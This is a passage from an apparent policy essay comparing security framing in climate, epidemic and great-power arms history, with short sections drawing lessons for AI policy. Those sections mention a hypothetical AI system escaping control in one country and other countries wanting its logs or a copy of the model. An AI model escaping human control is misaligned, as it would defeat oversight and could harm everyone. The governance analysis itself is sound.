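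Climate stayed on the Council's agenda after the veto. The United Nations' *Tracking the Security Council's Practice on Climate, Peace and Security* counts 16 further meetings since 2007 and more than 100 decisions that mention climate-related shocks, including the mandates of 18 peacekeeping and political missions. The number of such decisions peaked at 20 in 2021. However, *From silos to synergies* (Moe, 2024) points out that the Council still had no climate security resolution and no dedicated budget for the work. The added attention has helped some missions plan for droughts and floods, but it has little to do with emissions.

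### The retired generals

In the United States, the argument focused more on the country's own security. CNA (2007), a nonprofit that analyzes national security, published a report with the conclusions of 11 retired American generals and admirals. They called climate change a "threat multiplier" because they expected it to worsen poverty, food shortages and weak government in places that were already unstable, which could draw in American forces. Their chairman, General Gordon Sullivan, responded to calls for more certainty about the science by saying that soldiers never have complete certainty, and that "something bad is going to happen on the battlefield" if they wait for it.

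American climate policy had been stuck for years in a fight between the parties. *Klimakämpfe* ("Climate struggles"; von Lucke, Diez and Wellmann, 2016) reports, based on interviews in Washington, that defense think tanks hoped to use the military's reputation for honesty and neutrality to persuade conservatives. Greenpeace and similar groups saw the appeal of the security argument but agreed informally to stay out of the way so that their liberal image would not damage it.

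CNA's recommendations are a useful test because the same officers made them together, with the same justification. The officers wanted the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon to include climate change in their assessments and strategies. They wanted the military to use less fuel and to study the danger to its bases over the next 30 to 40 years. They also wanted the United States to help poorer countries cope and join other countries in setting long-term targets for cutting emissions.

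The security agencies did much of what they could on their own. They added climate change to the National Defense Strategy and an intelligence estimate in 2008, and to the Quadrennial Defense Review, then the Pentagon's main planning document, in 2010. In 2009 the Navy set up a climate task force and the CIA set up a climate center. The Pentagon and the Navy each wrote a climate "roadmap". But emissions targets needed Congress. Between 2007 and 2010 members introduced many climate bills that described warming as a security problem, and von Lucke and colleagues report that all of them failed.

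Security framing did little to calm the partisan fight over climate policy, despite hopes that it would. In *National Security and the Accelerating Risks of Climate Change* (2014), the CNA Military Advisory Board, by then 16 retired officers, wrote that they were "dismayed" at how polarizing the subject had become and complained of a lack of comprehensive action by the United States and the rest of the world.

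### Four countries compared

The American case alone cannot show whether the security argument or American politics was at fault. Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann compared the United States with Germany, Mexico and Turkey in *The Securitisation of Climate Change* (2016), to which *Klimakämpfe* is a companion article. They picked two rich countries and two middle-income ones. Within each pair, one had a good record on climate and the other a poor one, so wealth could not explain the difference. They read campaign groups' documents and 574 parliamentary debates, and held 20 to 25 interviews per country on average, covering 1990 to 2014. They sorted the arguments by whether speakers described a threat or a risk, and by whether the state, individual people or the planet was in danger.

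| | Main framing | Who promoted it | Policy that went with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Threat to the state | Defense think tanks | Military and intelligence planning |
| Germany | Danger to vulnerable people and the planet | Scientists, environmental and aid groups, the Green Party | Emissions cuts, aid, climate diplomacy |
| Mexico | Risk to individuals | Members of parliament, foreign and domestic campaign groups | 2012 climate law, protection of the population |
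| Turkey | Very little security framing | Mostly outsiders, such as the EU | Almost none |

Von Lucke and colleagues conclude that the form of the argument influenced the policy, especially whether a government addressed the causes of warming or prepared for its effects. In their account, who or what was in danger seems to matter most. Corry's distinction between threat and risk explains less, because threat language dominated in both Germany and the United States, although Germans added more talk of risk from the mid-2000s. Von Lucke and colleagues report that they found risk language fairly rarely and could not always separate it from threat language.

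An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the people who chose the framing also had policy preferences. Most of the American think tanks mainly wanted the defense establishment to take climate change into account, and it did. German scientists and environmental groups wanted lower emissions and worked in a country that trusted them and was wary of the military. The framing may have had some effect of its own in each case, but four countries are too few to tell how much.

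Security arguments were less successful in two of the cases, Mexico and Turkey. In Mexico, the British embassy and RUSI, a London defense think tank, ran workshops to interest politicians in the security effects of climate change. The Mexican foreign ministry saw the project as criticism of its security policy and meddling in internal affairs, and RUSI's final report was kept secret for six months. In Turkey, the governing party depended on economic growth, and the need for secure energy supplies crowded out discussion of climate security. Von Lucke and colleagues call this "counter-securitisation", meaning that one security claim defeats another.

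### How governments argued for cutting emissions

The Paris Agreement of 2015 came out of the UN climate convention, the forum that China and India preferred to the Security Council. Countries bargained there over development, money and how much more rich countries owed. The agreement places its goals "in the context of sustainable development and efforts to eradicate poverty", and each government sets its own target. Von Lucke and colleagues doubt that an agreement with self-chosen targets counts as an extraordinary measure. They add that the United States could join without changing its policy, because the agreement imposed no binding cuts.

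National laws also rested mostly on arguments other than security. Britain passed its Climate Change Act in 2008, after the economist Nicholas Stern argued in a government review that cutting emissions would cost less than the damage from warming. Members of Mexico's parliament used both security and sustainable development to argue for the country's 2012 climate law, and sustainable development mattered at least as much. In the United States, the federal limits on emissions that von Lucke and colleagues mention came from regulations under the Clean Air Act, an ordinary pollution law. Democrats promoted the largest American climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, mainly as a way to lower costs and create factory jobs, and no Republican in Congress voted for it.

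Germany is the best case for a link between security framing and emissions policy. In 2007 the government's scientific advisory council on global change called climate change a security risk and proposed transforming the energy system as part of the response. Von Lucke and colleagues think such arguments helped prepare the way for Germany's energy transition, but they see the transition mainly as a reaction to the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima. Germany had also been subsidizing renewable power by law since well before 2007. Security arguments therefore seem to have been a secondary cause at most.

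### Did the military change climate policy, or the reverse?

Some scholars think the framing militarized the issue. Betsy Hartmann warned in 2010 that stories about climate refugees and climate wars could give soldiers a larger role in development aid. Michael Brzoska and Angela Oels proposed a different term, "climatization", for the way security institutions absorbed climate change into their own work. The Copenhagen School's founders, however, had argued in 1998 that nobody had successfully securitized the environment, because no extraordinary measures had followed. Methmann and Rothe's later finding of piecemeal risk management is consistent with that argument.

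The disagreement over whether security framing succeeded is partly about what counts as success. Maria Julia Trombetta and Rita Floyd count an attempt to frame an issue as a security threat as successful if it makes possible a policy that would not otherwise have happened. The Pentagon's climate roadmaps probably meet that standard, but they do not meet one that requires emergency powers.

Climatization describes the American record best, because the Pentagon changed its own plans but did not take over energy policy. The German armed forces took up the subject only hesitantly. The more serious criticism of the security framing is that it drew effort away from cutting emissions. Von Lucke and colleagues find that the United States came to emphasize preparing for the effects of warming because this fit more easily into defense planning, and they worry that the emphasis draws attention away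 from the causes. They may be right, but it is hard to show that emissions bills would have done better without the generals' warnings, since Congress was already deadlocked when the generals spoke up. Survey experiments can test how people respond to climate messages, but not how a legislature would have voted.

### How long the gains lasted

The American gains have twice proved fragile. In the 1990s the Clinton administration set up an office on the links between military operations and the environment, and let scientists use intelligence capabilities to monitor the environment. Interest faded after George W. Bush took office in 2001 and terrorism displaced other security concerns.

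The second reversal was more abrupt. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked a 2021 order from Biden that had put climate change at the center of foreign policy and national security. That March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department "does not do climate change crap", and the intelligence agencies left climate change out of their annual threat assessment. The generals had hoped that the military's authority would protect the issue from party politics, but the military takes its priorities from elected civilians. A statute offers somewhat more protection, because both houses of Congress must vote to change it, while a president can revoke an executive order alone. Even so, Congress cut back many of the 2022 law's clean energy credits in 2025.

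Other governments have treated climate as a security issue more consistently. *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (Kyed and Chambers, 2026) reports that 11 missions still address climate, although funding cuts and American withdrawal from climate commitments have put new strain on the Council's work. *Climate Security* (Brown and Brubaker, 2026) reports that the British government announced its first Climate Security Taskforce in mid-2026, chaired jointly by the climate and defense ministries. The security argument can therefore survive for decades where the main parties accept the underlying problem, but it did not persuade American conservatives to accept that problem.

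### What carries over to AI

What happened to CNA's recommendations is probably the most useful precedent. If American security agencies accept loss of control as a threat, they will most likely start with steps they already have the money and authority to take, such as adding it to threat assessments, hardening their own networks and planning for an incident. These steps would help contain a limited loss of control, but they would not change how companies train or test their models, just as sea walls do not lower emissions. People could not adapt to a permanent loss of control, so preparation without prevention would be a worse outcome for AI policy than it was for climate policy.

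The failure of the climate bills is only weak evidence that Congress would reject a law on AI testing, because the two dangers have very different causes. Emissions come from power stations, vehicles, farms and factories in every country, and cutting them imposes costs on almost everybody. A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, so a safety standard would directly bind few firms. American officials also showed in the summer of 2026 that they could delay a model's release.

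It matters just as much that climate change has no single adversary. This may be why the generals' warning led to roadmaps and base assessments instead of action against another country. An official looking for an adversary in AI will think of China at once. Turkey may be the closer parallel here, with Trump's talk of winning the AI race playing the role that energy security played there.

The Security Council is likely to be even less useful for AI than it was for climate. In 2021 the United States, one of the largest emitters, voted for the climate resolution, and Russia vetoed it. The United States and China, which have the leading AI laboratories, both hold vetoes, and the United States, which objects to new global rules, could block a resolution on its own.

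## What did security framing do for the response to epidemics?

Epidemics are a better guide than climate change to what happens when a security argument succeeds, because governments have taken many emergency measures over epidemics and almost none over climate change. They have sent soldiers to build clinics, sealed off a slum, blocked exports of masks and put a general in charge of delivering vaccines. Epidemics also resemble loss of control over AI more closely, because a failure in one place can spread worldwide within weeks and the country where it starts holds information that everyone else needs.

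### AIDS and the Security Council

In January 2000 the Security Council devoted a meeting to AIDS in Africa, at the urging of Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador to the UN. The Americans argued that a disease killing so many soldiers, teachers and officials could bring down states. In July the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1308, a US-sponsored text warning that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". According to the United Nations (2000), it was the Council's first resolution on a health issue.

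The resolution made a large claim but called for only small measures. The Council asked the Secretary-General to train peacekeepers in prevention, and encouraged governments to offer their own troops voluntary testing, counselling and treatment. It provided no money and stressed that the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council had important roles. Rushton, who studies the politics of global health, therefore doubts many scholars' assumption that the resolution shows a successful securitization. He found that UN bodies had not come to talk about HIV mainly as a security issue.

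Spending rose soon afterwards, by UN estimates from under $2 billion a year on AIDS in poorer countries in 2001 to nearly $16 billion in 2009. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria opened in 2002, and in January 2003 President Bush announced PEPFAR, an American program that was to spend $15 billion over five years.

The timing fits other explanations at least as well as it fits the security argument. Early in 2001 the Indian drug company Cipla offered a year's treatment for about $350, when brand-name drugs cost more than $10,000, which made mass treatment in Africa affordable for the first time. Activists had campaigned for mass treatment for years, and American evangelicals had taken up the cause. Bush called PEPFAR "a work of mercy" in a speech that also made a long security case against Iraq, so he could have presented AIDS as a threat too but chose not to. Congress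 wanted more than half of the money to go to treatment, which mostly meant treating civilians. The security argument probably helped to get AIDS onto the agenda of presidents and foreign ministers in 2000, but cheap drugs and the moral campaign better explain the size of the program.

Elbe (2006), in *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?*, set out the arguments for and against the security framing while funding for HIV/AIDS was still growing. The framing could raise awareness and resources for a disease that governments had neglected. But it could also shift the response from civil society to military and intelligence bodies with the power to override the civil liberties of people living with HIV, and lead states to give soldiers and elites drugs first. Portraying the illness as an overwhelming threat could undermine efforts to make it seem normal, and the framing would make help for the sick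 depend on the donor's national interest. Elbe thought that securitization theory could not settle the dilemma, but that people who knew the dangers could at least make the argument more carefully.

The fear that generals would take over the AIDS response did not come true, but the worry about national interest has held up better. The Trump administration now gives health aid under its America First Global Health Strategy, and Brookings' *The new 'America First Global Health Strategy' could erode years of progress* (2026) examines the danger to PEPFAR's work in Africa. Cullinan (2026), in *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One*, describes a first year of secret terms, opaque purchasing and large sums that Congress had approved but the administration had not spent.

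The evidence behind Resolution 1308 was also weak. McInnes (2006), in *HIV/aids and security*, examined the Security Council's claims that AIDS endangered internal stability, national security and peacekeepers, and that war spread the disease. He found the evidence more mixed and the causal links weaker than the Council had suggested. In Botswana, AIDS was a catastrophe but not much of a security problem in the usual sense. UN estimates of the time put infection at more than a third of adults, yet the country remained peaceful and democratic.

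In *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, Selgelid and Enemark consider the argument that only pathogens that spread rapidly should be labelled security threats, because security measures may suspend ordinary rights. They also raise the objection that such a high bar would exclude slower diseases such as HIV.

### Indonesia puts a price on its viruses

H5N1 bird flu made rich countries fear for their own populations. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, almost all of them from birds, and scientists worried that it would evolve to spread easily between people. In November 2005, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare, much of it for vaccines and antiviral drugs. Other wealthy governments also built up stockpiles, and the world's factories could not have made enough for everyone.

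Vaccine makers needed recent samples of the virus, and Indonesia had more human deaths from it than any other country. For half a century, national laboratories had sent flu samples free of charge to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), which passed suitable strains to companies. Then Indonesian officials learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine, which Indonesia would have to buy at the market price if it could get any. In early 2007 the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending samples.

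Supari argued that a state legally owns the viruses found on its territory. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, written with plants and animals in mind, gives states sovereign rights over their genetic resources. She also suspected that foreign laboratories could use the samples to make biological weapons. Holbrooke, by then out of government, was among those who attacked this "viral sovereignty" as a danger to everybody. Without fresh samples, scientists could not tell whether the virus was adapting to people or whether the vaccines in development still matched it.

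In *Haggling over viruses* (2010), Elbe blamed the security framing for part of the dispute. In his account, fear of a pandemic set off a race for drugs and vaccines, poorer countries saw that they would lose it, and Indonesia realized that rich countries' preparations had made its samples valuable. Governments then began to judge a long-standing practice of scientific cooperation by what each got out of it. His explanation of the dispute's timing is persuasive, but the underlying grievance over the price of medicines was older, as the fight over AIDS drugs shows.

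A different and much milder flu virus caused a pandemic in 2009. Rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine by contract. WHO collected donations and sent 78 million doses to 77 countries, but most arrived after the worst had passed.

In 2011 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries agreed to share samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. In return, a vaccine maker that receives samples has to sign a contract with at least two commitments from a list, such as donating about a tenth of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the production line, or reserving a tenth for WHO to buy at an affordable price. Companies that use the WHO network that shares the samples also pay toward its costs each year.

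Indonesia's refusal got poor countries a better deal than they had under free sharing, but it took four years and put everyone at some risk in the meantime. The framework covers only influenza, so it did not help countries short of vaccines when a coronavirus caused the next pandemic.

### Soldiers against Ebola in 2014

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa began in Guinea in December 2013. By June 2014 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was warning that it was out of control, but WHO did not declare an international emergency until August 8, after two American aid workers had caught the disease in Liberia. On September 16 President Obama announced that he would send up to 3,000 troops. Two days later the Security Council called the outbreak "a threat to international peace and security" in Resolution 2177, which more than 130 countries co-sponsored. The following day the UN set up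 an emergency mission, UNMEER, which the Institute of Molecular Genetics of the Czech Academy of Sciences describes as the first UN mission to respond to a health crisis.

The resolution used stronger language than the Council had used about AIDS, and larger measures came with it. But American troops were on their way before the Council voted, so the resolution is better evidence that governments were already alarmed than that calling the epidemic a security threat led them to act.

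Results depended heavily on timing. In Liberia, new infections were already falling when the first treatment unit built by American soldiers opened in November. The soldiers finished 11 units, and *The New York Times* found that these had treated 28 Ebola patients in total and that nine had treated none. By then, Liberians had changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, with help from aid groups and burial teams. The troops helped more by running laboratories, moving supplies and training health workers.

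In Sierra Leone, British soldiers and civilians opened their first treatment center in early November, close to the epidemic's peak. A modelling study led by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski estimated that the extra treatment beds in that country, from all donors, had prevented about 57,000 cases by early February 2015, and that opening them a month sooner would have prevented another 12,500. These estimates do not isolate what the military did, but they suggest that a large emergency effort could work and that the delay reduced its effect.

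UNMEER closed in July 2015. Reviewers criticized it for bypassing the UN's existing system for coordinating aid. The epidemic had killed more than 11,000 people, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A New Ebola Outbreak Spreads Through Conflict and a Weak U.S. Response*.

Force also did some harm. In August 2014, Liberian soldiers and police sealed off West Point, a crowded slum in Monrovia, and fired on residents who tried to leave. A 15-year-old boy died, and the government lifted the cordon after ten days. The Security Council, by contrast, asked countries in its resolution to lift their border and travel restrictions, but Australia and Canada still stopped issuing visas to people from the affected countries.

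### Ebola again in 2026

The epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 2026 is a hard test of how long the lessons lasted. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by November 17, and Euronews' *Ebola outbreak kills more than 6,000 in DR Congo* (2026) reports more than 6,000 deaths by the end of the month. WHO has again declared an international emergency. According to Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses*, big donors announced help fairly soon after the outbreak became public, though health workers may have been very late to detect it.

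Funding then fell behind. Xinhua's *UN chief regrets lack of int'l attention to Ebola, calls for action* (2026) reports that in late August the UN had 48 percent of the $2.13 billion it wanted. António Guterres complained of a "virus of indifference" and said the outbreak was growing faster than any Ebola epidemic on record. The Security Council must have known about it, since ambassadors were expected to discuss the disease at a September meeting on the war in eastern Congo, according to Global Issues' *DRC peace deals fail to halt fighting as Ebola deepens crisis* (2026).

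WHO names insecurity as the greatest obstacle to the response, so money alone would not have stopped the epidemic. But much also depends on ordinary health care. By WHO's count, 452 of the 720 people who died in the three weeks before November 17 died outside treatment centers, and many of them were young children whom nobody had diagnosed in time.

There was also no vaccine for the Bundibugyo virus, one of the group of related viruses known as Ebola. The Ebola virus behind the West African epidemic has had a licensed vaccine since 2019. Canadian government scientists had developed it years earlier, partly with money for defense against bioterrorism, which supports the security argument. Scientists have known about the Bundibugyo virus for nearly as long as the vaccine research has existed, but its earlier outbreaks were small and remote. In the commentary *We Knew About the Bundibugyo Ebola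 Virus for 20 Years*, the health economist Jimenez blames scientific neglect and expects the next emergency to begin where health systems are weakest.

### Covid-19 and the scramble for supplies

Covid-19 threatened people everywhere, but the security claims that succeeded were national ones. In March 2020 President Macron repeatedly told the French that they were at war, and President Trump called himself a wartime president. At the UN Security Council, the United States and China spent months arguing over whether a resolution should mention the World Health Organization. The Council passed one on July 1, and it mainly called for ceasefires.

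At home, emergency action achieved a great deal. Operation Warp Speed, run jointly by the American health and defense departments, paid companies to build vaccine factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The first vaccines were ready in under a year, and researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccination prevented more than 14 million deaths worldwide in the year after it began. Warp Speed was only partly responsible, since Pfizer and BioNTech, which finished first, accepted a large American order but no American money for development.

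The record between countries was much worse. The World Trade Organization counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports of medical goods by late April 2020. Germany and France held back masks while Italy, their ally, was asking for help. Rich countries then bought up most of the early vaccine supply. COVAX, the program meant to share doses fairly, relied heavily on a factory in India, and India stopped exports in the spring of 2021 when infections there surged. COVAX's target was two billion doses by the end of 2021, but it did not deliver its first billion until January 2022.

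A government that runs short of masks has reason enough to keep them, whether or not it talks of war. India was protecting its own people during a terrible wave of deaths. Trade rules already let countries restrict exports temporarily to relieve a critical shortage, without pleading national security. Talk of war may have made the bans easier to defend, but showing that it caused them would require a comparable shortage in which governments avoided such language and shared their supplies. The vaccine contracts of 2009 suggest that it didn't, since rich countries went first then too, even though the pandemic was mild.

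### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

Governments tried to settle the matter by treaty. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, a day after a committee approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions (PAHO, *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement*, 2025). The abstaining countries included Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy and Poland (IISD, *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*). The United States, which was leaving WHO, took no part. The agreement is closer to risk management than to emergency rule, and it expressly denies WHO any power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination.

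The agreement's central bargain extends the 2011 influenza deal to other pathogens. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and participating manufacturers would make about 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO, donating at least half of that share. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which will set out the details. In May 2026 they missed their deadline for the annex and gave themselves another year.

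*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two designs under negotiation. Under the African countries' proposal, states keep control of samples and raw data, and users accept binding terms before they get access. The European Union's proposal would link existing laboratories and databases and give different users different kinds of access. Both proposals include legally binding contracts. The EU and other industrialized countries fear that strict terms from the earliest stage of research would slow science and lead companies to bypass the system. In a session reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026), Algeria replied for the African group that "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not win trust. Indonesia told the same meeting, nearly twenty years after Supari's refusal, that no country wants to depend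 on charity in the next pandemic.

In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) doubts that samples give poor countries much leverage over companies, because a company can often get the same virus or its sequence elsewhere. He would impose the duty to share when governments approve and buy the product. Pakistan's delegate rejected the premise, arguing that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having timely and lawful access that everyone can trace.

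Washington's bilateral health deals make Love's point more pressing. *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026) reports that more than 30 countries have signed one since December 2025, for a total of $20 billion. Zimbabwe pulled out, and its spokesman said that the United States had wanted biological resources and data without guaranteeing access to the vaccines developed from them. The article comes from China's state news agency, which has an interest in such complaints, but Indonesia made the same complaint in 2007. If enough countries accept these terms, the others will have less to bargain with in Geneva.

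The talks are continuing. After their November session, negotiators again promised to have the annex ready for the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

### How far the pattern holds

Critics of health security say the framing brings fast money and emergency action, favors diseases that frighten rich countries, neglects ordinary health systems and encourages hoarding. The claim about rich countries' fears has the best support, since it fits bird flu, the timing of the 2014 Ebola response and the lack of a Bundibugyo vaccine. The claim about speed needs qualifying. Help in 2014 was fast only compared with the months of inaction before it, and in 2026 the UN's plan was half funded despite an official emergency.

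The response to AIDS is hard to square with the criticism that security framing leads to neglect of ordinary health care. PEPFAR paid for clinics, laboratories and drug supplies in Africa for two decades, mainly for the benefit of people who posed no threat to Americans. But it was mostly arguments about mercy and justice that won support for the AIDS response. Ordinary health care may therefore be neglected less because a security argument is added than because no other argument has enough support. The critics' case is weakest on hoarding, because shortages explain most of it.

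A late response would be a bigger problem for loss of control than it was for Ebola. The beds in Sierra Leone saved many people even though they opened near the peak, but nobody could reverse a loss of control, in the strict sense, halfway through. Safety standards serve the same purpose for AI that permanent clinics serve in an epidemic, and the history of epidemics gives little reason to expect an emergency to produce such standards.

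The dispute over virus samples may be the closest parallel to AI. If an AI system escapes control in one country, engineers elsewhere will want its logs and perhaps a copy of the model, much as vaccine makers wanted Indonesia's viruses. A government that expects other countries to deny it their best models may ask for something in return. The 2011 framework shows that such a trade is possible, but it took four years to negotiate, even though the virus stayed mostly in birds.

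## Why have great powers agreed on some threats to humanity and not on others?

In the dispute over flu samples, a poorer country had something that rich countries needed. Nobody has had such leverage over the countries with the most dangerous weapons, so restraint has depended mostly on whether those countries could agree. The political scientist Nathan Sears wrote his doctoral dissertation on why they usually do not. Since his death in March 2023, other people have used his work to argue that treating AI as a national security matter will make loss of control harder to prevent.

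### Sears's theory

Sears started from Buzan and Wæver's idea of macrosecuritization. By his definition, macrosecuritization fails when someone with a reasonable claim to authority presents a danger as a threat to humanity's existence and offers hope through extraordinary action, but states do not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger".

He looked at ten attempts. The four that succeeded at least in part concerned biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons, the ozone hole, and nuclear winter (the cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities could cause). The other six concerned international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later "climate emergency", the loss of biodiversity, and AI.

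With no world parliament to act for humanity, the great powers decide the outcome, and Sears argues that two ways of describing the danger compete for their leaders' attention. In what Sears calls humanity securitization, leaders treat the danger itself as the enemy and respond with mutual restraint. In national securitization, they treat another country as the enemy and try to be stronger than it. When the national version wins, leaders fear their rival more than the danger they share with it. Sears thought three things affected which version wins: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence each side's advocates have at home, and what leaders believe about the threat.

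### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its government offered to give them up. A State Department committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, to work out how. Their report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. If a government seized a plant, the others would notice and have time to react. According to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied more on openness than on punishment, and so depended on American and Soviet cooperation.

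President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would dispose of its bombs, but only after the control system was working. On June 14 he told the UN's Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) calls the speech dramatic and its fears prophetic. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban the bomb, destroy every existing one within three months, and then work out the controls. The Soviet Union also wanted to keep its veto.

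At the end of December the Commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little effect without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949.

Sears's theory fits this story well. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. Baruch's speech was about the survival of humanity, but his plan let the United States give up its advantage last. The United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, in the middle of the talks, and Truman wrote to Baruch that month that America should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

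It is unclear whether a different framing would have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that its failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The American and Soviet governments expected very different things and had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946 the Americans had lost whatever hope they had. Even Oppenheimer's gentler version would have put foreign managers and inspectors inside the Soviet Union, and Stalin would probably have refused to allow that.

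Zaidi and Dafoe also found that some of the plan's supporters were realists, people who think about foreign policy in terms of power and national interest. Their support was often tenuous or cynical, but Zaidi and Dafoe think realist support may be crucial if governments are to adopt international control as policy.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. Public anger about chemical and biological testing influenced him somewhat, but his government acted largely for reasons of American security. The United States had nuclear weapons, so biological weapons added little to its power. They were also cheap, and American research might teach poorer countries how to use them to threaten the United States.

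The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not require routine inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and it was not until 1992 that President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military had caused the outbreak.

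In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to a colleague, Belfield (2023) asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention counts as a success. The great powers did agree on a rule, but Sears's definition requires a response that reduces the danger. By that standard, the convention failed badly for its first two decades, because the largest biological weapons program in history grew while it was in force.

From 1995, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol to add the missing checks. It would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft, and that December it tried to end the negotiating group's mandate. American officials argued that traditional arms control methods could not detect a biological weapons program, and that inspectors might learn the secrets of American biodefense laboratories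 and drug companies. They also argued that countries seeking weapons would use the protocol to weaken export controls.

They meant the controls of the Australia Group, an informal club of supplier countries formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods, which now include dangerous pathogens and equipment such as large fermenters, and each member licenses its own exports. Iran and several other developing countries considered this discriminatory. They pointed out that the convention also promises its members access to biology for peaceful purposes, and wanted the protocol to limit the controls. The Australia Group continued operating after 2001, while the convention still had no inspectors.

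Washington's rejection of the protocol is probably the closest precedent for the worry that governments will keep export controls and drop common rules. Its stated reasons included national security and protecting the export controls. However, the drug companies' objections were commercial, and the doubts about verification were reasonable, since a small weapons program can look very much like a vaccine plant. The European Union's members also belonged to the Australia Group, yet they supported the protocol. So a government could want both, and something more specific to Washington must explain why it chose only the export controls.

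### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040.

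The ozone treaty is the clearest success on Sears's list, but security politics played little part in it. American officials argued mostly from health and cost, citing forecasts of millions of skin cancers and an economic analysis that found the treaty's benefits would far exceed its costs. DuPont, the biggest producer of CFCs, came to support limits when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. European manufacturers suspected that selling substitutes was the whole purpose of the limits. The Soviet Union won permission to finish factories already in its five-year plan. Governments set a timetable, reviewed the science every few years and tightened the limits as they learned more. This process looks much more like Corry's riskification than like an emergency response, so the ozone treaty may be better evidence that great powers can deal with a global danger without securitizing it.

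Members of the Montreal Protocol also stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty and later stopped selling to them, which gave those countries a strong reason to join. These restrictions helped spread a common standard, because any country could escape them by accepting the same limits as everyone else. The Australia Group, by contrast, uses trade restrictions mainly to keep materials from governments and groups that might misuse them.

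### National security reasons to cooperate

During the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Neither government wanted West Germany to have nuclear weapons, and both wanted to stay ahead of everyone else. The treaty let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep theirs. The other signatories agreed not to acquire any in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a vague promise of disarmament talks.

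In 1972 the same two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each of them to defend only two sites against nuclear missiles. The reasoning was that if one side could shoot down the other's missiles, the other would build more, so both would be safer if they agreed to stay vulnerable. Belfield cites this as an example of great-power cooperation that Sears should have considered. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI points to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the treaty, as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of survival. It concedes that SALT did not fully succeed in reducing existing arsenals.

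Fear of a nuclear war that would destroy everyone influenced these agreements, especially after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But officials defended them at home in the language of deterrence and military balance, so it is hard to say that concern for humanity outweighed national security. Even *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025), which supports abolishing nuclear weapons, says success depends on states "formulating" humanity's survival "in their own national security interests". If that is right, advocates need to change how leaders understand the national interest, but may not need to replace it.

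Cooperation of this kind lasts only while both sides think it serves them. The United States left the missile defense treaty in 2002 because it wanted protection against smaller states such as North Korea. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

### Is the theory circular?

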